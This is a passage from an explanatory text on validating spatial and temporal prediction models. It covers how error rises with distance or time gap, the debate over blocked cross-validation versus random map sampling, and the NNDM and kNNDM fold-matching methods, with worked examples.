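| Nearest neighbour | The value of the closest sample | Rises strongly, and is high at long distances |
| Ordinary kriging | A weighted average of the samples, with weights from the variogram | Rises to about the overall spread of the data |
| Linear regression | The four predictors | Rises least |
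| Kriging with external drift | The same regression, plus interpolation of its residuals | Lowest nearby, and still low far away |
| Random forest | The four predictors | Low nearby, but above linear regression beyond about 500 m |

The interpolators do badly at long distances because they rely entirely on nearby samples. A linear regression also improves at short distances, even though it makes no explicit use of neighbours. If a test sample comes from an unusually contaminated patch, its neighbours probably do too, and including them in training pulls the fitted surface up a little. A random forest can adjust much more closely to such a patch, which helps when it predicts nearby but tends to hurt when it predicts far away. *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, a 2026 paper on weighting held-out errors, also points out that non-spatial models can do worse as the distance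 grows.

Brenning also measured how much each predictor contributes at each gap size by scrambling that predictor's values, predicting again, and recording how much the error increased. For linear regression, the contributions of elevation and distance to the river hardly changed with the size of the gap. For the random forest, they were larger at small gaps, which suggests that the forest had memorised local versions of the relationship. A predictor whose contribution disappears as the gap grows is unlikely to help in a new region.

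Random ten-fold splits tested the models at an average distance of 116 m from the training data, and ten spatial clusters tested them at 298 m. The random forest ranked among the best two methods in both tests, because neither distance was long enough to show it falling behind the linear regression.

### Forest biomass in central Africa

Ploton and colleagues plotted error against the size of the gap between training and test data for their map of forest biomass, which had looked quite accurate under random folds. The map was based on an inventory of 11.8 million trees in 113 logging concessions. The team dropped pixels that had gaps in the tree cover, fewer than three plots, or recent clearing or fire, which left 28,225 pixels of one square kilometre each. They then trained a random forest to predict biomass using nine variables from the satellite sensor MODIS and 27 describing climate,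 terrain and soil.

The spatial test grouped the pixels into 44 clusters, each at most 150 km across, and held out one cluster at a time.

| Test | R² | RMSE, tonnes per hectare |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, ten random folds | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| Random forest, 44 spatial folds | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| Predicting the training mean everywhere | Not reported | 82 |

R² here is the squared correlation between predictions and observations, so it does not measure systematic bias. Under the spatial folds, the forest's mean squared error was 1 − (77.5/82)², or 11%, lower than the error from predicting the mean.

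The team then ran buffered leave-one-out on 1,000 randomly chosen pixels with 16 radii from 0 to 150 km, which meant fitting 16,000 random forests. R² was about 0.50 with no buffer, fell to about 0.15 at 50 km and was practically zero beyond 100 km. Because the clusters had no buffer between them, the 44 spatial folds had given about the same result as a 50 km buffer, even though some clusters were three times that wide.

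Beyond 100 km, the error levelled off at the same value as the mean-only model's. A second random forest, given only latitude and longitude, had almost the same error as the full model at every radius. The team could also use the 36 predictors to locate a pixel to within about 25 km. They conclude that the full model relied mainly on each pixel's position relative to the training pixels, and that the satellite and environmental variables have little or no power to predict biomass at this scale.

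Similar curves don't prove this on their own, since two models can reach the same score in different ways. The result at long distances is stronger evidence, because if the random forest had learned a general link between reflectance or climate and biomass, it should still have predicted better than the mean-only model at 100 km.

The conclusion may not apply to every biomass map. All the pixels had nearly complete tree cover and held 296 tonnes of biomass per hectare on average, while the MODIS signal stops responding to added biomass at around 100 tonnes per hectare. A model that can't distinguish one dense forest from another could still distinguish forest from savanna. The team also found less obvious overfitting with linear models and acknowledged that other ways of using the satellite data might work better.

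### Why the error rises, and how to find out

Three things can push the curve up, and a buffer often causes all of them at once:

- **Lost local information.** The observations most similar to the test point are no longer in the training set.
- **A smaller or skewed training set.** The model has fewer observations, and may have lost most of the examples of some environment.
- **Distribution shift.** The remaining data come from places or periods with different conditions or relationships.

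Sample size is the easiest to check. The modeller counts the observations that each buffer removes, deletes the same number at random instead, and predicts the same test points. Any increase in error must come from the smaller training set, because most of the test points' neighbours are still in it.

Skew needs a slightly different control. For each observation inside the buffer, the modeller keeps it and deletes the observation outside the buffer with the most similar predictor values. The training set loses roughly the same mix of environments but keeps the test point's neighbours. For a 50 km buffer, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

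| Training data | Error variance | Likely reason for the increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except the test point | 0.40 | |
| Same number deleted at random | 0.43 | Fewer observations |
| Same number deleted, matched on predictors | 0.48 | Skewed environments |
| Everything outside the buffer | 0.85 | Lost neighbours or distribution shift |

The matched deletion only works if similar observations exist outside the buffer. If there are none, the buffer has removed that environment from the training data. Ploton and colleagues avoided the most obvious cases by checking each test pixel at the largest buffer radius. If any of its predictors fell outside the range of the remaining data, they replaced it with another pixel. The fall in R² therefore can't come from extrapolation in a single predictor, though the forest may still have had to predict for combinations of values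 that were absent from its training data.

In the invented example, most of the rise (0.37) could come from either lost neighbours or shift. To separate them, the modeller can train two models on equal amounts of data, both from beyond the autocorrelation range so that neither has useful neighbours. If the range is 20 km, one model might use samples 20 to 60 km from the test area and the other samples 200 to 240 km away. If the second model does clearly worse, conditions or relationships probably differ between the regions. If the two do equally well, lost neighbours are the more likely explanation.

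A model with only coordinates as predictors can help show whether error rises because nearby training points are lost. If its error rises with distance in the same way as the full model's, the loss of local information probably accounts for much of the rise. The difference between the two models' errors at long distances then gives an idea of what the other predictors add.

The effect of sample size can be tiny. For an ordinary regression with p coefficients and n training observations, the error variance at new points is roughly

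error variance ≈ σ²(1 + p/n)

where σ² is the variance that the predictors can't explain. The Meuse regression has five coefficients. Its average training set dropped below 100 samples only for distances over 1,000 m. Going from 154 samples to 100 raises the error variance by less than 2%, so sample size explains very little of that curve.

The effect can be much larger when a model has many coefficients. In the solar farm study, Zhang and colleagues widened the gap around the test farms from 25 to 100 km in steps of 5 km, keeping the test farms the same. Errors generally rose. For two of the richer sets of satellite features, they rose more steeply with ordinary regression than with ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients towards zero. This would be expected if ordinary regression was running short of data, since there were only 284 farms to begin with. A random deletion control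 would show whether that is the reason.

Another solution is to keep the training set the same size at every distance. Brenning did this in a second example, which classifies fruit crops in central Chile from satellite images. Each model trained on 100 of the 400 fields, all drawn from outside the buffer. The error rate rose with distance up to about 500 m, as test cells stopped falling inside training fields, and then increased only slightly over several kilometres. The number of training fields was constant, so it can't explain the early rise.

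The African study did not control for sample size, but its clusters averaged about 640 of the 28,225 pixels, so a 50 km buffer probably removed only a small share of the training data. Yet R² had already fallen by more than two-thirds at that distance.

### A worked example in time

A simple forecasting model shows how lost proximity and drift produce different curves. Suppose a utility predicts daily electricity demand from temperature:

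yₜ = βₜxₜ + uₜ

Here xₜ is temperature, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, and uₜ represents everything else that affects demand. The values of uₜ have variance 1 and correlation φ between consecutive days. The coefficient βₜ follows a random walk, changing each day by a small random amount with variance τ², as people buy or replace air conditioners.

The training data end on day s, and the utility predicts demand h days later. To keep things simple, assume that it has learned βₛ and uₛ exactly and knows the temperature on the day it predicts. Its best prediction is βₛxₛ₊ₕ + φʰuₛ, and the error has two independent parts:

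- uₛ₊ₕ − φʰuₛ, with variance 1 − φ²ʰ
- (βₛ₊ₕ − βₛ)xₛ₊ₕ, with variance τ²h

The total error variance is therefore

error = (1 − φ²ʰ) + τ²h

The part in brackets is the one-neighbour formula again, with the neighbour h days back. With φ = 0.8 and τ² = 0.01:

| Gap h, days | Lost proximity | Drift | Total error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 1.09 |
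| 50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

At first, nearly all the error comes from the lack of nearby training data, but that contribution can't exceed 1. Drift keeps adding 0.01 for each day of the gap. A measured curve that levels off therefore suggests that the error comes mainly from the lack of nearby training data, while one that keeps rising suggests distribution shift.

The modeller has to test far enough ahead to see the difference. The error rises by only 0.15 from day 5 to day 10, so a curve that stopped at day 10 would seem to be levelling off. It then rises by another 0.41 by day 50, almost entirely because of drift.

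Shift does not always produce a steady rise. If the coefficient varies around a fixed average instead of following a random walk, the drift part levels off too, but later. A sudden change, such as a new tariff, produces a step at one date. The error can also keep rising because the training set shrinks as the gap widens. The modeller can rule this out in a time series by training on a window of fixed length, such as the 365 days before the gap.

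### Measured curves from satellite data

As the gap grows, the measured error sometimes rises steeply and sometimes hardly at all, even with the same model. In *A Generalizable and Accessible Approach to Machine Learning with Global Satellite Imagery*, Rolf, Proctor and colleagues (2020) turned each satellite image of about one square kilometre into 8,192 numbers and used ridge regression to predict seven quantities across the United States. They divided the country into a checkerboard, trained on the black squares and tested on the white ones. They repeated this for squares from 0.5° to 16° wide (about 40 to 1,400 km), with four grid positions for each width.

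The gap is smaller than the width of a square, because a point in a square is on average a sixth of the width from the nearest edge. Test points are therefore an average of about 60 km from the training squares when the squares are 4° wide, and about 230 km when they are 16° wide.

| Quantity | R² on a random test set | Change as the squares grow |
|---|---|---|
| Forest cover | 0.91 | Small at every width |
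| Night-time lights | 0.85 | Small at every width |
| Population density | 0.72 | Down 10% at 16° |
| Income | 0.45 | Down 19% at 4°, then fairly stable |
| Road length | 0.53 | Down 33% at 4°, then fairly stable |
| House price | 0.52 | Down 35% at 4°, then fairly stable |
| Elevation | 0.68 | Steady fall, down 49% at 16° |

Trees and street lights look much the same everywhere, so it makes sense that a model of forest cover or lighting would transfer well. House prices depend partly on things like school districts, which nearby houses share but images don't show. The early drop and later plateau are consistent with the model losing this local information.

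The steady fall in performance for elevation could reflect distribution shift or a gradual loss of local information. With 0.5° squares, plain interpolation between training points predicted elevation with an R² of 0.95, and it lost its advantage over the image model only at larger distances. Elevation evidently stays similar over long distances, so training points could remain informative as the gap widens. A continuing rise in error is good evidence of distribution shift only at distances well beyond the autocorrelation range.

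Sample size explains little of these results. Each checkerboard model trained on about 40,000 images, compared with 64,000 in ordinary five-fold cross-validation. In a separate test, Rolf and colleagues found that doubling the training set from 32,000 to 64,000 images raised R² by 0.005 for forest cover and 0.027 for road length, the smallest and largest gains among the seven quantities. The checkerboard lowered R² for road length by much more, about 0.17. Sample size also can't explain the shape of the curves, because the number of training images stayed roughly the same at every width.

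Curves from different models can cross, which means that the best model depends on the gap. Corley, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *MIND the Gap*, compared models that describe any location on Earth from its coordinates alone. Their own model, MIND, gives each location 3,072 numbers that summarise satellite, climate, photographic and species data. The first numbers describe broad patterns and the later ones add local detail. The team used these numbers to predict a wide range of quantities, with random folds and with blocks of up to 40°. The average R² for the regression tasks was:

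| Method | Random | 2° blocks | 10° blocks | 20° blocks | 40° blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation from coordinates | 0.675 | 0.435 | 0.187 | 0.093 | −0.053 |
| MIND, all 3,072 numbers | 0.642 | 0.492 | 0.280 | 0.211 | 0.019 |
| MIND, first 64 numbers | 0.504 | 0.447 | 0.309 | 0.281 | 0.128 |

Interpolation performed best of the three under random folds, where 93% of test points were within 25 km of a training point. With 10° blocks, 94% of test points were more than 25 km from any training point, and the 64 broad-scale numbers performed best. Local detail evidently improves predictions near the training points but worsens them farther away, much as with the random forest on the Meuse floodplain.

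The averages at different block sizes may not be strictly comparable. One dataset covers only California, which is about 10° across, so 40° blocks could hardly divide it into five folds. If some datasets drop out as the blocks grow, part of the change along each row comes from averaging over different datasets. Comparisons between methods at the same block size are more reliable, because all the methods used the same datasets.

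### How much a time lag costs

Error can rise over time just because later periods are harder to predict. The cleanest comparison keeps the test period the same and changes only the age of the training data. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (Cai and Ye, 2025) makes this comparison on TabReD, a benchmark of timestamped tables for tasks such as predicting delivery times. TabReD's standard split validates on the data just before the test period, so the training data end earlier. Cai and Ye moved the training data up to the start of the test period but kept the same validation and test sets.

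Removing the lag improved performance by 1.62% on average across three models. The largest gain, 2.19%, was for ModernNCA, which predicts from the training rows most similar to the test row. One would expect such a model's performance to drop most when its most recent examples are missing. The average effect is small, and the comparison doesn't show whether recent rows help because they are close to the test period or because older relationships have gone out of date.

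Cai and Ye also measured how much the data differ between dates and found weekly and yearly cycles as well as long-term trends. Data from exactly a year ago may therefore resemble today's more than data from six months ago. An error curve for such a series could rise, fall and rise again, so a modeller should test lags covering at least one full cycle before deciding that the error has levelled off.

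Comparing an old model with an updated one on the same data also holds the test period constant. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) compares a model trained once in January 2012 with one updated every month. The difference in their performance grew over time. A harder month should affect both models, so this is fairly good evidence that the old model was ageing.

The same comparison can show that a model's age matters less than it seems. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), fraud detectors lost 24% to 30% of their F1 score over four periods. The score of the model that was never retrained fell from 0.27 to 0.20. A model retrained on the third period scored 0.30 on the first period and 0.22 on the fourth, a similar loss even though the fourth period is closer to its training data. Most of the decline therefore seems to come from the later periods being harder to classify. Fraud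 became slightly rarer between the second and third periods, which usually lowers F1, but probably not by this much.

Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, measured model ageing over much longer periods. One of their datasets contains 37,921 portraits of American high-school students from 1905 to 2013, which the models classified by sex. They trained each model on all portraits up to a cut-off year, tested it on every period, and plotted accuracy against the number of years since the cut-off.

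When predicting sex from portraits, convolutional networks were the most accurate at first, scoring about 93% on the period where training ended, but they averaged only 79% on later periods. A small network with no built-in assumptions about image structure started at 69% and lost seven points. The accuracy curves crossed at long gaps, where every model was close to chance. The models that were most accurate at first seem to have relied on details such as hairstyles, which distinguish the sexes well in one decade but not in another. When classifying scientific papers by subject, most models lost only about three points of AUC over time.

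The portrait curves are harder to interpret at the largest gaps because they mix the effect of the gap with the effect of sample size. A gap of 80 years is possible only for models whose training data end by 1933, and these models also have the fewest portraits to learn from. One could separate the two effects by testing every model on a single decade, such as the 2000s, and training each on the same number of portraits from before its cut-off.

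In some series, error does not rise gradually as the gap grows. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) tracks forecasts of processor and memory use in 16 series and finds mostly constant error with small fluctuations. On one machine, the error rose sharply between weeks 20 and 25, when the data changed. Averaging over many start dates would spread an event like this across a range of gaps and make it look like slow drift. Plotting error against the calendar date as well as the gap helps distinguish the two.

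### Choosing a gap to report

If a model has one clear use, the gap should reflect the distances over which it will predict. The modeller can compute the distance from every place on the planned map to its nearest training point and read the error at those distances off the curve. Linnenbrink and colleagues treat the distribution of these distances as a proxy for how difficult the predictions are. On the Meuse floodplain, most of these distances are around 50 to 120 m, where the curve is least certain because no two samples are closer than 44 m and few are much closer than 100 m.

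The average distance can be misleading if the distances vary a lot. Suppose half of a map is 2 km from the nearest sample, 30% is 20 km away and 20% is 60 km away. With the one-neighbour formula and the correlation length of 40 km used earlier, the average error variance over the map is 0.43. The error variance at the average distance of 19 km is higher, at 0.61, because the curve rises steeply at first and then flattens. Reading the error at several distances, or matching the folds to the whole distribution of distances, is better than using the average distance.

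For forecasts, the relevant gap depends on the retraining schedule. A utility that retrains its model every month and predicts one day ahead needs to know the error for gaps of about 1 to 31 days. The error after a year matters only if retraining might stop. Holzinger and Colletti similarly recommend considering the time between retraining runs when choosing a model, since the model that is most accurate at first may not remain so.

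Brenning argues that modellers should stop using the range of residual autocorrelation as the minimum gap. The range depends on the model, and a model that overfits gives misleading residuals. Interpolation also relies on nearby data, so a test that removes all of it does not measure how well the model interpolates. Roberts and colleagues do treat the residual range as a minimum, but the disagreement is largely about how the model will be used. A gap of 926 m is clearly too large for testing a map of the floodplain, but it may be too small for testing a model that will predict in another valley. The range still helps in planning the curve, because the largest radius should go well beyond it.

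When a model's maker can't foresee how other people will use it, the whole curve is more useful than any single point on it. The plot should include the mean-only model, a simple interpolator and the number of training observations left at each distance, so that readers can check whether the model still beats the alternatives at the distance that applies to them. Ploton and colleagues used their curve to map the expected R² across central Africa from each pixel's distance to the nearest inventory data.

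## When blocked splits overstate error, and how to match folds to the place of use

Blocked cross-validation overstates a map's error when the test points lie farther from the training data than most places on the map do. The problem is worst when the samples cover the mapped area evenly. Some statisticians conclude that modellers should never use blocking to assess a map and should instead test it at randomly selected new locations. Where that is too expensive, newer cross-validation methods arrange the folds so that the test distances match the distances over which the map has to predict.

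### Sampling the map at random

The fullest case against blocking comes from Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. They start from what map accuracy means. For a map of N grid cells, the RMSE is

RMSE = √[(1/N) × Σᵢ (ẑᵢ − zᵢ)²]

where ẑᵢ is the map's prediction for cell i and zᵢ is the true value. This is a fixed property of a finished map of a defined area. Nobody can measure every cell, but a team can estimate the RMSE from a probability sample. This is a sample in which every cell has some chance of selection, and the team knows that chance for the cells it selects. In the simplest design all cells have the same chance, and the team averages the squared errors over the cells it visits.

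Suppose a team visits 100 random cells and finds an average squared error of 0.40. If the errors are roughly normal, the standard error of that average is about 0.40 × √(2/100), or 0.057. The estimated RMSE is then 0.63, with a 95% interval from about 0.54 to 0.71, and the team can calculate both without a variogram or a buffer.

Autocorrelation makes no difference here because the errors on a finished map are fixed, and only the team's choice of test cells is random. Even if the errors form large patches, picking one cell doesn't make its neighbour any more likely to be picked. On average, the share of test cells right next to training points is the same as the share of all map cells right next to them.

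De Bruin, Brus and colleagues (2022), in *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation*, attribute much of the enthusiasm for blocking to confusion between two meanings of independence. In a variogram model, two places are independent if their values are uncorrelated, whereas in a survey, two selections are independent if making one does not affect the other. Random selection guarantees independent selections even when the values are correlated, and that is enough for an unbiased estimate.

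Cells can also have different chances of selection. Suppose 40% of a map lies near roads, and a team visits 80 random cells there but only 40 in the remote 60%. If the mean squared errors are 0.2 near roads and 0.6 elsewhere, the area-weighted estimate for the map is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.44. Averaging all 120 squared errors equally would give 0.33, which is too low. Wadoux and colleagues recommend designs that use strata or clusters to keep costs down, and note that other teams have used them to check global maps of land cover and biomass.

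The guarantee covers only the area and period that the team sampled, so a random sample of this year's map does not estimate next year's error or the error in a neighbouring country. The team also has to visit every cell it selects. If it skips the 15 steepest of 100, its estimate applies only to the more accessible land.

Sometimes a modeller can get close to a probability sample by splitting existing data. *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* describes a global map of tree height whose makers held out one square, 960 m wide, at a random position in each satellite image tile. The tiles are about 110 km wide, and training patches could be as close as 360 m to the test square. If reference heights exist throughout each tile, the squares are close to a random sample of the map. Their average error should then be a good estimate of the map's accuracy, even though someone who sets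 buffers by the autocorrelation range might well reject the 360 m gap as too small.

Wadoux and colleagues criticise blocked tests of a map for leaving out places near the training data, which are part of the map and usually the easiest part to predict. They add that holding out a whole region can make the model extrapolate more in the test than it will in use. Smaller blocks reduce the extrapolation but bring test points back within the autocorrelation range of the training data, which blocking was supposed to prevent. Wadoux and colleagues see no proper solution to this conflict, and they also object that the result depends heavily on the analyst's choice of blocks or radius.

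They do accept cross-validation where a team can't afford a new sample. They say random folds may come close to the true accuracy, but that "this is an assumption that cannot be verified in practice".

### The Amazon experiment

To test their argument, Wadoux and colleagues took an existing map of forest biomass for a 928 by 1,642 km rectangle of the Amazon basin and treated it as the truth. They drew 500 cells, each 1 km wide, and trained a random forest on them with 28 predictors describing climate, terrain, soil and satellite reflectance. Because the map gave a "true" biomass for every cell, they could compare the model's actual RMSE with several estimates of it. They repeated this 500 times for each of three sampling designs.

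The spatial folds and buffered leave-one-out followed the method of the central African biomass study. The exclusion radius was 350 km, slightly more than the autocorrelation range of the biomass.

| Estimate | Regular grid | Random sample | Clustered sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random sample of 500 cells | Unbiased | Unbiased | Unbiased |
| Random folds | Nearly unbiased | Nearly unbiased | Too optimistic |
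| Spatial folds | Too pessimistic | Too pessimistic | Too pessimistic |
| Buffered leave-one-out, 350 km | Far too pessimistic | Far too pessimistic | Far too pessimistic |

In the clustered design, random folds understated the error, but the spatial methods overstated it by more. This is the strongest evidence against blocking, because blocking ought to help in that design.

Much of the pessimism probably comes from the buffer's 350 km radius. With n random samples in an area A, the average distance from a place on the map to the nearest sample is about ½√(A/n), which is 28 km here. The buffer tested the model at more than twelve times that distance. A circle of that radius also covers a quarter of the rectangle, so many of the models lost a good part of their training data. The experiment shows convincingly that a gap as wide as the autocorrelation range is wrong for this map, but not how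 well a much smaller gap would have worked.

The biomass values came from another map rather than from ground plots. Wadoux and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter, because the variable only needs to have spatial structure. That seems right for comparing the cross-validation schemes, but real forest may be harder to predict than a smooth map, so the biases there may differ in size.

The follow-up by de Bruin and colleagues, whose team includes all four people who wrote the 2021 paper, found an exception. They mapped biomass and soil carbon in western Europe from about 5,000 points, with 100 samples from each of five designs. The most clustered design copied the layout of the central African forest data, which left large parts of the map without any samples. Blocked folds came closest to the true accuracy for this design, though they were still biased. For the less clustered designs,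 giving more weight to errors in sparsely sampled areas worked better than blocking. The critics' own results therefore support blocking over random folds when much of a map is far from any data, although the critics would rather collect more samples or map a smaller area.

### Do the two sides measure different things?

Defenders of blocking often reply that they are assessing a model, while their critics are assessing a map. Mahoney and colleagues call these aims subtly but importantly distinct. They argue that assessing a map requires a representative sample, whereas people assess models when they don't have one, for example when they tune a model, predict for an unsampled region or rely on data from easily accessible places. Wadoux and colleagues had already objected that nobody had explained what validating a model means. The studies they criticise report an overall RMSE, as a map assessment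 would.

The reply is sound when a model will be used in a new region, since holding out distant blocks at least tests some kind of transfer. It is much weaker when a study maps the region it sampled and reports the blocked error as the map's accuracy. Both sides are then discussing the accuracy of the same map, and the blocked error is usually a biased estimate of it.

A model has no single transfer error, because its error in a new region depends on how far that region is from the training data and how much it differs from them. If the blocks are 50 km wide and the new region is 500 km away, the error from blocked splits may be as misleading as the error from random splits.

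Many maps fall between the two cases, such as the map of central Africa made from samples taken only in logging concessions. Random folds test such a map at points too close to the training samples, and large blocks may test it at points too far from them.

### Random and blocked scores as bounds

Some researchers report scores from both random and blocked splits. In *Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image-label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley*, Parajuli, Dahal and Dahal (2026) trained networks to recognise six kinds of land use in 408 satellite images that they had labelled by hand. Moving from a random split to a blocked one lowered the main score by up to 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than the difference between the best and worst networks. They treat the two results as bounds on the true performance.

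This works if the random score is too high and the blocked score too low, as with the clustered samples in the Amazon. It fails if the true performance is worse than both, and that is quite possible in Kathmandu. The images cover a nearly continuous area, so anyone who needs new predictions will mostly need them outside it. Parajuli and colleagues had also lost the images' coordinates, so they formed blocks from the order in which the mapping software had exported the images. They acknowledge that this probably left some neighbours of the test images in the training set.

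Zaytar, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *Crop Mapping Evaluation under Sampling Bias*, found cases where the true value fell outside the range between the two scores. They simulated field surveys of 1,000 labelled parcels each in five European regions where farmers declare the crop on every parcel. They then trained classifiers to separate the most common crop from all others, and calculated the true macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over the two classes) on a random sample of 5,000 parcels.

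When the simulated survey picked parcels uniformly, random folds were off by less than 0.01 on average in every region. When it favoured large parcels, low ground, gentle slopes or a single pilot district, random folds overstated macro-F1 by at least 0.10 in one or more regions, and by 0.20 in the worst case. Blocks 5 km wide hardly helped. In one simulated survey of low ground in Vaucluse, in southern France, the scores were:

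| Test | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Random folds | 0.903 |
| Blocks of 5 km | 0.887 |
| True value for the region | 0.769 |

Under the most harmful survey rule in each region, the blocked score was too high by as much as 0.18.

Blocking only changes how far the held-out labels are from the training labels, and can't make up for hill farms that surveyors never visited. Larger blocks might have lowered the score, but only by making lowland parcels harder to predict, so any match with the true value would have been partly luck. Zaytar and colleagues chose regions where they expected large effects, so the typical bias is probably smaller. Oversampling parcels near roads, perhaps the most familiar kind of bias, changed the score by no more than 0.02 in any of the five regions.

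### Matching distances

Meyer and Pebesma take a position between the two camps, arguing that tests of a map's accuracy have to resemble the predictions the map requires. A random sample produces this resemblance automatically, but with clustered samples the modeller has to create it by controlling the distances between folds.

Mila, Mateu and colleagues (2022), in *Nearest neighbour distance matching leave-one-out cross-validation for map validation*, developed a method for doing so, known as NNDM. It uses three distributions of nearest-neighbour distances. Each is a curve that gives the share of distances no longer than r:

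- G_sample(r) uses the distance from each training point to the nearest other training point. These are the test distances in ordinary leave-one-out.
- G_map(r) uses the distance from each location on the map to the nearest training point.
- G_cv(r) uses the distance from each held-out point to the nearest point still in the training set, under a particular split.

NNDM makes G_cv as similar as possible to G_map. It starts from leave-one-out cross-validation and compares the two curves from short distances to long ones. Wherever G_cv is higher, too many held-out points have a training point within that distance, so the algorithm removes the neighbours of some of them from the training data until the curves agree. A fixed buffer would remove all neighbours within its radius for every held-out point.

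*Nearest neighbor distance matching Cross-validation in CAST* (Milà, 2026) applies NNDM to two sets of weather and air quality stations in Spain. The 195 temperature stations are spread fairly evenly over the country, so NNDM removed almost none from the training data and the RMSE barely changed, from 0.86 to 0.88 °C. The 124 stations that measure fine-particle pollution are concentrated in a few areas. Removing an average of four or five neighbours, which left 119 stations for training, raised the RMSE from 2.89 to 3.25 µg/m³ and lowered R² from 0.35 to 0.19. The true error of both maps is unknown, so we can't tell from this example whether 3.25 µg/m³ is right.

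### How kNNDM chooses its folds

Like any leave-one-out method, NNDM needs one model per observation. Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *kNNDM CV*, adapted it to k folds. They measure the mismatch between the test distances and the map distances with the Wasserstein statistic:

W = ∫ |G_cv(r) − G_map(r)| dr

W is the area between the two curves, measured in units of distance. If both curves have the same number of distances, you can easily compute W by hand by sorting each list from shortest to longest, pairing the distances in order, and averaging the absolute differences.

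The modeller supplies the training points, the outline of the map and the number of folds. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Test whether the samples are clustered, using a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test of whether G_sample lies above G_map. If the p-value is 0.05 or more, return ordinary random folds.
2. Otherwise, group the training points into q clusters by their coordinates. Repeat this for up to 100 values of q, from k up to the number of points, trying small values more densely.
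3. For each q, merge the clusters into k folds. The algorithm orders the clusters along the direction in which the samples are most spread out, and puts neighbouring clusters in different folds. It leaves any cluster with more than 1/k of the data unmerged.
4. Compute W for each candidate and keep the split with the smallest value.

The algorithm searches over the number of clusters, from a few, which gives large, contiguous folds and long test distances, to one per point, which gives interleaved folds and short distances.

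Here is a small example with two folds. Eight samples lie along a road, at 0, 1, 2 and 3 km and at 12, 13, 14 and 15 km. The map needs predictions every 2 km, at 0.5, 2.5, 4.5 and so on up to 14.5 km. The distances from these eight places to the nearest sample, in order of size, are

0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5, 3.5, 3.5

In ordinary leave-one-out every test distance would be 1 km, so the samples look clustered. With only eight points the formal test would not be significant (p is about 0.14), but suppose the algorithm carries on anyway. Three of its candidates are:

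| Clusters | Folds | Test distances, km | W, km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Every second sample | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | Alternating pairs: 0, 1, 12, 13 and 2, 3, 14, 15 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.75 |
| 2 | The two ends of the road | 9, 9, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12, 12 | 9.00 |

For the alternating pairs, the differences are 0.5 six times and 1.5 twice, which sum to 6 and average 0.75. No other candidate does better, so the algorithm would choose this one. A blocked split might instead hold out a whole end of the road. That would test the model at distances of 9 to 12 km, although the map in this example never predicts farther than 3.5 km from a sample.

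Even the best match is imperfect, because two of the eight map locations are 3.5 km from a sample and the chosen folds never test beyond 2 km. NNDM allows finer control, because it can hold out the sample at 0 km and remove only those at 1 and 2 km, which leaves a test distance of 3 km. kNNDM can't discard samples this way, because it must assign every one to a fold.

W can be large even when the folds are well chosen. In Milà's example, kNNDM returned random folds with a W of 9.4 km for the temperature stations, almost twice the 4.9 km for the clustered pollution stations. On a square grid of samples with 10 km spacing, every held-out point is at least 10 km from the training data however the folds are arranged, but the average place on the map is only 3.8 km from a sample. As a result, the method slightly overstates the error for regularly spaced samples. W is useful for comparing splits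 of the same data, but not for comparing datasets.

### How well matching works

Linnenbrink and colleagues (2024) tested kNNDM on an artificial variable calculated from climate data for the Iberian Peninsula. They drew 100 samples of 100 points for each of five sampling patterns and trained a random forest on each sample. Random folds gave reliable estimates when the points were randomly distributed but understated the error when the points were clustered. Folds made from ten spatial clusters mostly overstated the error, and their estimates varied the most. kNNDM gave reasonably reliable estimates for all five patterns and did about as well as the leave-one-out version. With 4,000 strongly clustered points, forming the folds and training the models took 1.2 minutes with kNNDM and 4.8 days with the leave-one-out version.

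The team also checked whether W predicts how good an estimate is by comparing W with the estimate's error across all candidate splits, including the badly matched ones. W explained 66% of the variation in error for RMSE, 60% for R² and 73% for the mean absolute error. A badly matched split is therefore a clear warning that the estimate may be poor. The comparison included some very poor splits, so it is weaker evidence that small differences in W matter.

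A second test, on biomass across Europe with 5,000 samples at a time, was less favourable. W explained only 28% of the variation, and kNNDM underestimated the error for strongly clustered samples. Linnenbrink and colleagues suggest that differences in the predictors may matter too. Across a continent, two places that are each 100 km from the nearest sample can differ so much that one is much harder to predict than the other.

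The smallest W does not always give the best error estimate. For strongly clustered samples in the first test, two folds gave the best match but overstated the error, probably because each model trained on only about half the data. Four or six folds gave better estimates despite a worse match. Linnenbrink and colleagues recommend four or five folds for strongly clustered samples and at least ten for random or regular ones. They also recommend pooling the held-out predictions before calculating the RMSE, because the matching applies to all the folds together.

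### The Amazon study repeated

Linnenbrink and colleagues (2026) used the Amazon map again, with the same 28 predictors, 100 repeats and four sampling designs. The samples were random, biased (with some areas left out), clustered, or confined to one region while the model predicted for another. They compared random folds, spatial blocks, kNNDM and a new random sample of the whole prediction area.

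| Design | Random folds | Spatial blocks | kNNDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Test distances about right | Too long | About right, reliable estimate |
| Biased | Too short | Too long | Closer to the map's, reliable estimate |
| Clustered | Too short | Too long | Closer to the map's, reliable estimate |
| New region | Far too short | Much closer, but estimate too optimistic | Much closer, but estimate too optimistic |

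In the first three designs, kNNDM avoids the conflict that Wadoux and colleagues thought had no solution. Its folds are chosen so that the model extrapolates only about as much in the test as it will on the map, not so that they are independent. Linnenbrink and Meyer helped develop kNNDM, so they are not neutral judges of it. However, their results for random folds agree with the critics', and both groups would prefer a probability sample to any kind of cross-validation.

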